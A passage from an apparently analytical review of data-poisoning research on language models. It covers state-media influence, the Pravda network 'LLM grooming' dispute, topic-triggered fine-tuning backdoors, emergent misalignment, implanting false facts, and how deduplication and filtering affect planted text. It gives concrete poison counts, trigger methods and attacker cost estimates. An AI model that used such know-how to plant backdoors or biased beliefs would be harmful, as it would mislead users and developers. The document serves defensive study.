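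This is far from showing that a few thousand articles could change a new model's answers about China. Waight and colleagues point out that Llama 2 had little Chinese text in its original training and that it was trained on the articles last. Even a world-famous subject can have little competing text in a particular language, and the effect was strongest in Chinese and in languages that share some of its characters, such as Japanese.

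### What deployed models do

Waight and colleagues couldn't change commercial models' training data, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. If state media had influenced the models, the Chinese answers should be more favourable to the government. Human raters, who didn't know the original language, chose GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favourable 75% of the time for questions about China and 53% of the time for other questions. For questions about China, an AI judge chose the Chinese answer 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus. Questions from real users gave a similar result.

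The team also compared 37 countries where at least 70% of a language's speakers live. Models tended to be more favourable to a government in the local language when the country had less press freedom. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the findings held when the team repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.5, which showed the same pattern across 38 countries.

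Language comparisons can't prove that state-written articles caused the difference. People writing in a country's own language may be kinder to its government for other reasons. Censorship also removes criticism while official media add their own text. Removing criticism increases the government's share of on-topic text far more than publishing a few hundred extra articles would, and an outside attacker usually can't do it.

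Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had aimed this material at language models. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats its key phrases consistently and writes in a language with little other text. Their case for China depends on all three conditions, so it fits the earlier experiments on consistency and competition, but it doesn't support the claim that a small, fixed number of documents is enough.

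### The dispute over the Pravda network

Some people believe that Russia is already trying to do this. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). One reason for the suspicion is that few people read the sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them.

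A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers. Many people took this as evidence of "LLM grooming", the practice of filling the web with false text so that it ends up in a model's training data or search results.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for mixing answers that endorsed a false claim with answers that flagged it as false. In their own test, run from two countries, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The network's sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, and four of those used the sites to support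 a false claim.

All 34 references came in answers to very specific questions, 14 to questions from NewsGuard and 20 to questions the researchers had modelled on obscure Pravda stories. None came in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite these sites because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

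The finding about obscure subjects is useful, but it doesn't rule out grooming. The researchers reasoned that successful grooming would produce references on all kinds of subjects. Under the counting model, though, planted text should work first on subjects where it competes with little other text. A data void explains why an attempt succeeds, but the attempt may still have been deliberate. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and security, argues that data voids and deliberate grooming are both present.

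The study also asked only 13 questions, all on a single day in April 2025. The overall 5% depends on which questions the researchers chose, so it's a poor estimate of how often ordinary users encounter such claims.

### Learned in training or found by search?

Both sides of the dispute were mostly studying chatbots' use of web search, not data poisoning. Many chatbots search the web and write their answers from the pages they find. A false page can affect such an answer on the day the page goes online, without changing the model's weights. Only one page has to rank highly in the search, so neither the poison count nor the on-topic share in the training data limits the attack.

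A link to a Pravda site shows that the chatbot found the page, not that the model learned the claim in training. Some of the stories NewsGuard used were from as late as February 2025. If a chatbot repeated one of those in March, the story almost certainly came from a search, because training and releasing a model takes longer than that.

Answers that support false claims without linking to Pravda sites are harder to interpret. In the 2025 audit, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but Copilot provided nearly all the links to Pravda sites. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or accepted the premise of a leading question.

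Studies from 2026 report higher rates, but they also concern search. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Of the 128 answers from each model, 70% and 71% respectively repeated contested or false claims from sites aligned with the Kremlin. GDI chose subjects where it expected the chatbots to fail, so the 14-fold difference from the 2025 audit doesn't mean that chatbots became that much more vulnerable.

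The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers that five models gave about claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% directly rebutted them. Demos pointed out that people place false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots will find it. A study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, described in Riddle, found that a question's subject affected references to pro-Kremlin sources much more than its language did.

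To find out whether the Pravda network has changed what models learn, researchers would need to ask the same questions with search switched off and compare models trained before and after the stories appeared. Even then, a false answer about an obscure laboratory in Armenia wouldn't show that the network could change how a model generally describes the war in Ukraine, because the network's stories on the war would have to compete with years of news coverage.

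## Does fine-tuning need less data than pretraining?

About 50 fine-tuning examples can change how a model writes about a famous politician, far fewer than any pretraining experiment has used to shift how a model treats a well-known subject. Teaching a model specific false facts is harder. In the most thorough study, it took thousands of documents even in fine-tuning.

### Why fame offers little protection

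Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and changes them only in response to the new examples. The news articles that shaped how a model writes about Joe Biden are no longer in the data, so they can't counteract an attacker's examples. The 52,000 examples used to fine-tune Alpaca, an early open assistant, include only seven that mention Biden. An attacker who adds 52 more supplies 88% of the examples that mention him.

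The pretrained view still matters, because it determines how far the model has to move. Suppose *p* is the probability of the planted answer, and *z* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) is its log-odds. In a simple model that adjusts *z* directly, one training step on a poisoned example changes it by

change in *z* = *η*(1 − *p*),

where *η* is the learning rate. While *p* is small, each example adds about *η*. If the odds against the planted answer are 1,000 to 1, *z* starts at −6.9, and if they are a million to 1, it starts at −13.8. Reaching even odds therefore takes only about twice as many examples in the second case. Real fine-tuning changes weights that many answers share, so this is only a sketch, but it shows why a thousandfold stronger starting view needn't require a thousand times more poison.

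The model also has less opportunity to forget poisoned examples during fine-tuning. Alpaca's training goes through the data three times in about 1,200 steps, so one of 52 poisoned examples would appear every eight steps on average, and no further pretraining follows.

This advantage should shrink if the fine-tuning data include clean examples on the same subject, because those compete with the poison. Souly and colleagues found that increasing the clean data a hundredfold had little effect, but none of the added examples contained the trigger. Attackers also need a way to get their text into the fine-tuning data, which is harder than publishing a web page, although some developers train on text from users or on public datasets.

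### From 100 examples to 26

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 model on about 5,000 examples of tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The poisoned examples were meant to make the model label any text that mentioned a famous film character as positive. With 100 wrongly labelled poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled 92.8% of negative texts containing the character's name, averaged over 13 tasks that were not in its training data. When the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, the figure was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

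The team could even make the model treat an insulting phrase about an actor as positive. They concluded that 100 examples can overwrite a very strong tendency from pretraining. However, the test measured which label the model chose, so it doesn't show that the model would write anything kinder about the actor. The 92.8% figure also came after ten passes through the data, and after two passes it was 21.4%.

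The variety of poisoned tasks mattered as well as the number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task when a chosen phrase appeared. When they put 756 poisoned examples into two training tasks, the phrase lowered performance on new tasks by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points it took off a clean model's performance. When they spread the same number of examples across 36 tasks, performance fell by 43 to 46 points.

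In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), Yan, Yadav and colleagues instructed an OpenAI model to answer requests about Biden negatively, then added the requests and answers to Alpaca's data without that instruction. They tested the resulting models on 200 new requests about Biden and used ChatGPT to judge the tone. The clean model gave no negative answers. The share of negative answers was 26% with 26 poisoned examples, 40% with 52 (0.1% of the data) and 44.5% with 520.

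The 40% is close to the most this method could achieve. When told to be negative, the OpenAI model that wrote the poisoned answers was negative in only 44% of cases on the same test. Some requests asked for neutral facts or for Biden's achievements, which leave little room for criticism.

Yan and colleagues also poisoned two other subjects, OpenAI and abortion, with 520 examples each. Negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI and from 10% to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was harder to shift because the pretraining data contain much more about it. But the model that wrote the poisoned answers gave negative answers 76.5% of the time for OpenAI and 34% for abortion, so the fine-tuned model nearly matched it on both. The poisoned answers about abortion were probably less negative, so the comparison is weak evidence that more pretraining data makes a subject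 harder to shift.

The change was also mostly limited to the targeted subject. With the Biden poison, negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36% for Donald Trump. The largest spillover came from the OpenAI poison, which raised negative answers about DeepMind, a competitor, from 6.2% to 11.5%.

### Adding clean examples on the same subject

In a less well-known test, the same team kept the number of poisoned examples about Biden at roughly 260 and added clean ones. Pretraining research lacks a test like this, which holds the model and the poison count fixed. The table's predictions come from the counting model, scaled to match the first row.

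| Clean examples on Biden (calculated) | On-topic share of poison (calculated) | Negative answers, predicted | Negative answers, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 137 | 65% | 30% | 29.0% |
| 267 | 49% | 23% | 21.5% |
| 397 | 40% | 18% | 14.5% |
| 527 | 33% | 15% | 13.0% |

The match is surprisingly good for such a crude model. With 200 test requests, a three-point difference could easily be chance. A fixed number of poisoned examples clearly lost much of its effect as the number of clean examples on the subject grew, even though nearly all of the 52,000 examples were about something else.

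Clean examples gave even more protection against a different poisoned behaviour, adding a pointless line to any Python program. Alpaca's data already contained 131 clean Python examples. With 260 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the line appeared in 29.3% of programs. With the original 131 clean examples, it appeared in 17.1%. With about 520, it appeared in only 1.2%, while the counting model would predict about 10%. This is possibly because a model tends to write the most probable continuation, so a line that appears in a minority of its training examples may hardly ever appear in its output.

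### Topics and trigger words compared

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared backdoors triggered by a topic with backdoors triggered by particular words in the request. They assumed the attacker builds the model and can poison any share of the fine-tuning data, so they tested poison rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%. The model was Llama-2-7B-chat, and the topics were again Biden, OpenAI and abortion. Another model rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the clean model's answers averaged 0.13.

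Topic triggers generally produced more negative answers than trigger words, but most of the difference came from the method that Yan and colleagues introduced. At a 5% poison rate, that method raised the score to 0.45 for Biden, 0.51 for OpenAI and 0.25 for abortion. Poisoning all the data gave almost the same scores. The two methods that used trigger words averaged 0.21 and 0.22 across topics and rates.

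Ordinary fine-tuning on the same topics had almost no effect until all the data were poisoned. The scores were between 0.13 and 0.15 at a 50% rate and between 0.24 and 0.58 at 100%. The main difference between the two methods was the source of the poisoned answers, which GPT-4 wrote for the successful method and Llama 2 itself wrote for the other. Changing the source had more effect here than changing the share of poisoned data tenfold. Das and colleagues think GPT-4's answers were better training data.

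None of the methods made the models much more positive. The best score was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the clean model. The researchers argue that positive answers are harder to learn, and they found that the clean model assigned them lower probabilities than negative ones. A simpler explanation is that the clean model was already so positive that it had little room to become more so. In the 2023 experiments, where the clean model answered positively about abortion only 35.5% of the time, positive poison raised this to 73%, a larger change than the negative poison produced on the same subject.

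Most of the poisoned models scored 0.40 to 0.46 on the MMLU exam, close to the clean model's 0.46. The exceptions came from training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which lowered the score to about 0.2 in several runs on Biden.

The team also tried two defences. CROW fine-tunes a suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer. It left much of the strongest negative bias in place, lowered exam scores substantially and made some positively poisoned models more negative than the clean one. CleanGen checks each word the model is about to write against a trusted model's probabilities and replaces suspicious words. It removed more of the bias than CROW did and did little harm to exam scores, but requires running two models at once.

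### A dialect as a trigger

A dialect can also be a trigger. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired requests in African American Vernacular English with toxic answers based on racial stereotypes. They fine-tuned several small models on 4, 40 or 200 of these pairs mixed with about 4,000 clean examples, and on 50, 100 or 200 mixed with 15,000. An automatic classifier then scored the toxicity of the models' answers to requests in this dialect and in standard American English.

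With 200 poisoned examples, the scores for requests in the dialect were:

| Model | No poison | 200 with about 4,000 clean | 200 with 15,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.6 | 23.8 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 5.3 | 35.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.0 | 2.5 | 24.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 | 14.5 | 20.0 |

Scores for standard English were usually much lower, so the dialect worked as a trigger in several runs. In three of the four models, the same 200 examples had a larger effect in the larger dataset, so there is no consistent sign of dilution. But the results are too erratic to establish a threshold. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 16.6 with 50 examples and 1.5 with 100. The researchers conclude that minimal exposure significantly increases toxicity and that larger models are more vulnerable, but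 these scores don't consistently support either claim.

### Broad change from narrow data

Poisoned data may not need to mention the subject it affects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers called this effect "emergent misalignment".

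In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect from bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, again with 6,000 examples per subject. They also varied the share of bad answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong (1,500 examples) or when 75% of the code was insecure (4,500 examples). Because the total never changed, the experiment can't show whether the number of bad examples or their share matters. The team warns that these fractions are not a lower limit.

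Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. Imitating a malicious character makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, along with its other habits. They found an internal feature that was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. If they are right, fine-tuning makes an existing pattern more likely instead of teaching a new one, which would help explain why so little data can affect such a broad theme.

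The feature became more active when only 300 of the 6,000 examples (5%) were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in the test. It is unclear whether such a hidden change would matter to users.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives another reason to doubt simple thresholds. It reports that models fine-tuned on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations can behave badly only in certain contexts. For some questions, the bad behaviour appeared suddenly above a certain share of insecure code, while for others it peaked at an intermediate share and declined as the share rose further.

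Low rates of misalignment also need to be compared with a proper baseline. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports that after fine-tuning on odd but harmless preferences about aesthetics or, in a separate case, toilet humour, between 4.5% and 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned. If a few percent of answers are bad after fine-tuning on poisoned data, the poison's content may therefore have little to do with it.

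The effect was easy to reverse. When the OpenAI team trained the insecure-code model for 35 more steps, with four examples of secure code in each, misaligned answers almost disappeared. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. Clean fine-tuning similarly removed much of the company bias in the experiments by Graf and colleagues.

### Implanting a false fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a finished model on many AI-written articles, textbook passages and similar texts that all treat a false claim as true. Anthropic researchers described the method in April 2025 as a tool for safety research. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) then tested how thoroughly it changes a model. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they normally used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and an equal number of ordinary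 web pages.

The model typically began to treat the false fact as true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, it usually gave the false answer to direct questions if the claim was fairly plausible. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones, provided the total amount of training stayed the same. For a less plausible claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%.

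Plausibility made a large difference throughout. A claim that a golfer had turned down a new tournament was easy to implant, while a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law was much harder. The best predictor of success was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer, which explained about 60% of the variation on most tests. The model's rating of how plausible the claim sounded was a weaker predictor. Pretraining therefore offers some protection, which depends on how strongly the model already favors the true answer, as in the log-odds sketch. The attacker does not have to match the number of pretraining documents.

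Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. One model learned that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. If that belief is deep, it should affect the code the model writes for a smart oven or its estimate of a bakery's repair costs, even if nobody asks about baking temperatures. Implanted claims usually did affect such tasks, except for the most absurd ones. They also mostly survived when the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false, and when another model argued against the claim for four turns.

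The false capitals that Tian and Rizoiu implanted had much less effect on related decisions. The variety of the documents may explain part of the difference. When the total was fixed at 40,000 documents, making them more varied hardly changed answers to direct questions but greatly increased the effect on indirect ones. Two attacks with the same number of poisoned documents can therefore look equally successful on direct questions and have very different consequences.

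The implanted beliefs had limits. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a smaller model, simple classifiers trained on the internal activity could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones, which were mainly about recent events. A classifier's success doesn't prove that the model represents the claim as false, because the classifier may detect some other trace of the artificial documents.

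Surprisingly, the models learned the more plausible claims about as well when a warning at the top of each document labelled it as false. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones also made no clear difference, but contradictions between documents weakened the documents' effect. The preference for newspaper-style text that Li and colleagues found may therefore matter only when sources disagree.

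Smaller document sets may produce weaker changes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with the false fact also stated in the prompt. Their belief in the false facts did not hold up under repeated objections, and it was weaker than that of models trained on 10,000 documents per fact. But the two groups were also trained with different methods, so the number of documents may not explain the difference.

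### How the amounts compare

| Study | What changed | Poisoned examples | Other fine-tuning data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Label given to texts with a famous name | 100 | About 5,000 examples | 92.8% wrong with false labels, 55.6% with correct ones |
| Yan and colleagues | Tone about Biden | 26 | 52,000 examples, 7 on Biden | 26% negative |
| Yan and colleagues | Tone about Biden | 52 | 52,000 examples, 7 on Biden | 40% negative |
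| Yan and colleagues | Tone about Biden | 260 | 52,000 examples, about 527 on Biden | 13% negative |
| Das and colleagues | Tone about three topics | 5% of the data | 95% of the data | Negativity up from 0.13 to 0.25–0.51 with the best method |
| Abbas and colleagues | Toxicity towards a dialect | 200 | About 4,000 or 15,000 examples | Scores from 2.4 to 66.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | General misalignment | 1,500 (health) or 4,500 (code) | 4,500 or 1,500 good answers | Misalignment appears |
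| Slocum and colleagues | One false fact | 2,000–10,000 documents | Ordinary web text | False fact begins to take hold |

The difference from pretraining is clearest for tone. The Biden experiment limited each poisoned answer to 100 words, so its 52 answers came to at most about 7,000 tokens, or 21,000 over three passes. In pretraining, Graf and colleagues needed about 260,000 tokens to move a small base model's preference between two companies by 10 points. The two experiments used different measures, but a 40% rate of openly negative answers is surely the larger change.

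For false facts, fine-tuning did not need less data than pretraining. Slocum and colleagues used 1 million to 5 million tokens in fine-tuning, at least as many as the roughly 1 million per pair that Zhang and colleagues used in pretraining. But Slocum and colleagues set a harder task, requiring the model to state the claim in its own words, and they trained only a small set of added weights. Their model was also ten times larger and had already finished its training. Nobody has planted the same claim in the same model at both stages, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between tone and fact comes from the stage of training and how much from what the attacker wants the model to learn.

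## What do deduplication and filtering change?

In most of the pretraining experiments, researchers added poisoned documents directly to the training data. Text that an attacker publishes on the web would first have to get past the software that developers use to remove duplicates and low-quality pages.

That software removes clean text as well. Suppose a fraction *f* of the *n* poisoned documents survives, along with a fraction *g* of the *m* clean documents on the same subject. Then

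- poison count = *fn*
- on-topic share = *fn*/(*fn* + *gm*).

If deduplication and filtering keep 5% of the poisoned documents and 5% of the clean text on the same subject, the number of poisoned documents falls to a twentieth, but their share of the text on that subject stays the same. The lower count matters a lot for a rare trigger, where the attacker mainly needs enough documents. On a common subject, cleaning lowers the poison's share only if it removes a larger fraction of the poison than of the clean text.

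### How software finds duplicates

Exact deduplication computes a short code (a hash) from each document's text. Identical texts have identical hashes, so the software can keep one copy and delete the rest without comparing every pair.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues also searched for passages that recur inside otherwise different documents. They joined the whole corpus into one string and sorted its suffixes, the stretches of text from each position to the end. In "banana", the suffixes "ana" and "anana" end up side by side because both begin with "ana", which shows that "ana" occurs twice. The team removed repeated passages of 50 tokens or more.

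For documents that are nearly the same, most developers use MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, give their settings for FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens:

1. List every sequence of five consecutive words in each document.
2. Apply 112 hash functions to the list and keep the smallest value from each.
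3. Divide the 112 values into 14 bands of 8.
4. Count two documents as duplicates if all 8 values agree in at least one band.
5. Group documents that a chain of matches connects, and keep one from each group at random.

Let *s* be the similarity of two documents, meaning the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. For any one hash function, the chance that their smallest values agree is *s*. With *r* values in each of *b* bands, the chance that the software matches them is therefore

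1 − (1 − *s<sup>r</sup>*)<sup>*b*</sup>.

With FineWeb's settings, the software has about a 5% chance of detecting two texts as duplicates at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and 99% at 0.85. If someone copies a 100-word text and changes one word in the middle, the two versions share 91 of their 101 distinct five-word sequences, so their similarity is 0.9 and the software almost certainly catches the copy. Two people who write separately about the same subject share few five-word sequences, so deduplication keeps both texts.

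Deduplication reduces 250 copies of one article to a single document but keeps 250 separately written articles. The number of poisoned documents therefore means little unless we also know how varied they were.

Semantic deduplication compares documents by meaning instead of wording. In the method from *SemDeDup* (2023), as NVIDIA's documentation describes it, a model converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then sorts the embeddings into clusters, compares the pairs within each cluster and keeps one document from each group of sufficiently similar ones. This method removed half of a large image collection with little loss of performance.

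Embedding-based deduplication is the only one of these methods that could recognise the same claim in different words, but it is hard to set up well. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined 128,408 pairs of programming problems and training texts, and found that embedding similarity was a useful but imperfect guide to which pairs were duplicates. Articles that reach opposite conclusions about Boeing may have similar embeddings because they share a subject, so deduplication with a loose threshold could delete a rebuttal and keep the false claim.

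### What repeated text does to a model

Developers remove duplicates partly because models memorise them. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, a web corpus whose makers had already removed some duplicates. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the original C4, copied 1.9% of its output from long passages in the training data. Training on a deduplicated version reduced this to below 0.2%.

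*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. The counting model predicts ten times as often.

These studies measured word-for-word copying, but later work shows that inexact copies in the training data also strengthen a model's memory of a passage. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) inserted 100-token passages and altered versions of them into the training data of four small models. A version with 10% of its tokens replaced strengthened memory of the original 60% to 65% as much as an exact copy did. AI-written paraphrases had 13% to 34% of an exact copy's effect, and the effect was larger for paraphrases that shared more wording with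 the original.

Ordinary deduplication misses many slightly altered copies of a passage. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a corpus whose makers had removed near-duplicate documents, for passages that still appeared about 1,000 times. On average, each had around 4,000 further versions that differed by 14 edits or fewer. These versions remained because two documents can differ as a whole even when they share nearly the same passage.

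An attacker who wants to spread a claim doesn't need the model to remember exact wording. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient for each of 1,000 documents, which is the direction training on that document would push the model's weights. In small models, the gradients for a text and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts, but in more capable models they were clearly more alike.

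The two results are compatible. Shilov and colleagues tested whether small models recognised a particular passage, and they note that larger models may rely more on meaning. The gradient result is more relevant to a planted opinion, although Kazdan and colleagues didn't test whether paraphrases change a model's answers.

Their theory also offers a way to measure variety. If *n* documents all have the same meaning, and *ρ* is the average similarity of their gradients, they provide as many independent directions as

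*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1))

unrelated documents. With *ρ* at 0.1, 250 documents are worth only about 10. A developer would regard most of them as wasted data. But the same agreement makes their combined push about five times as strong as that of 250 unrelated documents, which is what an attacker wants. Two sets of poison can therefore look equally varied to MinHash and push a model by very different amounts.

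### How deduplication can help the poison

Deduplication removes repeated mainstream text about a common subject as well as repeated poison, so if the poisoned documents differ from one another, their share of the remaining text can rise.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open models of that name, describes deduplication that reduced 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion, a quarter of the original number. Removing exact duplicates left 12.8 billion documents, removing near-duplicates left 9.8 billion, and removing repeated passages brought the total to 9.7 billion.

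In the earlier example, 250 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones discuss the same politician. If deduplication and filtering remove three-quarters of the clean documents but none of the poisoned ones, the poisoned share of documents about the politician rises from about 0.25% to 1%.

A fourfold rise is probably too high. The corpus combined 104 crawls of the web, so many duplicates were the same page captured on different dates. A poisoned page that stayed online would lose its extra copies too. Deduplication helps the attacker mainly by removing copies of clean articles that other sites republish. Lee and colleagues found that 13.6% of the articles in a news corpus were near-duplicates, compared with 0.4% of Wikipedia pages. Losing 13.6% of the clean documents would raise the on-topic share only to 0.29%, though the news corpus had already gone through some deduplication. The real effect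 may lie between that figure and a fourfold rise.

Mainstream accounts that say the same thing in different words also survive deduplication. Kazdan and colleagues compared 192 million documents from a deduplicated corpus. In samples of more than about 10 million, close matches in meaning were much more common than expected from the trend in smaller samples. A well-established view can therefore keep much of its numerical advantage.

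Deduplication is very effective against poison that consists of copies. If every site in the Pravda network carried the same article, thorough deduplication would leave roughly one copy in the corpus.

Not every developer removes duplicates across the whole corpus. When Penedo and colleagues tried this for FineWeb, they removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls. In one crawl from 2013, the remaining text was worse than what they had removed, with more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords, so they deduplicated each of the 96 crawls separately instead. A poisoned page that stayed online throughout could therefore appear dozens of times in FineWeb but only once in the Olmo 3 corpus.

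### When developers repeat text on purpose

Some developers later add repetition back, which is called upsampling and can favour mainstream text. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) warns that too much deduplication may discard useful information about how often a document naturally appears, so the model's developers record the number of copies.

*FineWeb2* (2025) describes a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages, whose developers used such records to decide how often to repeat each document. They grouped documents by number of copies, measured what proportion of each group their quality filters rejected, and gave weights of up to 10 to the groups with the lowest rejection rates. In French, the filters rejected an above-average proportion of both the documents with no copies and those with the most copies, and both groups got a weight of 1. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a corpus of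 European Portuguese, also suggests higher weights for documents with more copies, but with a cap for very large groups, which are often spam.

Under such a scheme, a separately worded poisoned page would usually appear once, while a widely republished news story might appear several times. If the clean documents in the example had an average weight of 3, the on-topic share would fall from 1% back to 0.33%.

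How much this protects a subject depends on which text developers repeat. In the Olmo 3 corpus, mathematical web pages grew from 34 billion tokens to 152 billion and computer code from 137 billion to 409 billion, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks shrank from 3.7 billion to 2.5 billion. Upsampling whole sources therefore did little to strengthen encyclopedia text about politicians or vaccines. The developers also repeated web pages with high quality scores, but those scores don't measure factual accuracy, so a well-written false page could also be repeated.

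Repeating training data can make a model perform worse, which limits how far developers can use repetition to outweigh poison. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), the average score on one set of tests fell from 55.0 when the model was trained on its data once to 49.0 when it was trained on a sample ten times.

### How much planted text reaches the training data?

Besides their company-preference experiments, which measured the effect of poison already in the corpus, Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would get there through public comments on other people's web pages. To avoid affecting real sites, they replaced existing comments in archived pages with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through the software used for the Olmo 3 corpus.

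They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in their sample. The planted text survived the conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. The overall chance that a randomly chosen page would carry the planted text into the corpus was therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The filters removed pages for reasons such as odd length or excessive repetition (28.8% passed), for not being in English (40.4% of the remaining pages passed) and for low quality scores (47.1% passed). Document-level deduplication made no difference, probably because it compares whole pages, and pages with the same comment can be otherwise unrelated. But if the software compared the sampled pages only with one another, it would also have missed copies elsewhere on the web.

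The filters didn't remove planted comments much more often than ordinary ones, 7.2% of which passed. Pages with planted text also seem to pass about as often as pages in general. Rule-based and language filters together passed about 12% of the pages with planted text, and similar filters kept 15% of the web documents collected for Olmo 3. In the formula above, *f* and *g* were therefore fairly close, so filtering greatly reduced the number of poisoned documents but probably had little effect on their on-topic share.

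At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to reach about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible, but the planted texts were far shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiments. Matching the amount of text would take about 8,400 comments in the final corpus, so the attacker would have to reach over 6 million pages. For a subject with 500,000 clean documents, a 10% share would take 55,600 poisoned ones under the counting model, and the attacker would have to reach more than 40 million pages.

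The estimate of 0.13% may also be too high. It assumes an attacker can post on every page with comments, but in a separate count only about 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account, and some sites have other protections. It also comes from a single set of cleaning software. Commercial developers may collect and filter pages differently, and most don't publish their methods. The team found no advertising text in more than a million advert slots on archived pages, so poison placed in those adverts, rather than in comments, wouldn't have reached the corpus.

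### Rewriting removes triggers better than claims

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects four kinds of poison, with 257 to 310 documents of each. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia:

| Planted text | What the team looked for after rewriting | Documents in which it survived |
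|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Content of the answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

If a developer rewrote the whole corpus, about three of 250 documents with a gibberish backdoor would still contain it, far fewer than in any attack that has worked. About 163 of 250 documents with a claim about Boeing would still contain the claim. Rewriting usually kept the harmful answers but removed their trigger, so the model would have little chance to learn to connect the two.

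Rewriting therefore seems to defend much better against artificial triggers than against claims about common subjects. A good paraphrase is supposed to preserve what a page claims, true or false. It presumably preserves most clean claims too, so the on-topic share would hardly change. The team tested only artificial trigger strings, so the results don't show what would happen to a trigger made of ordinary words.

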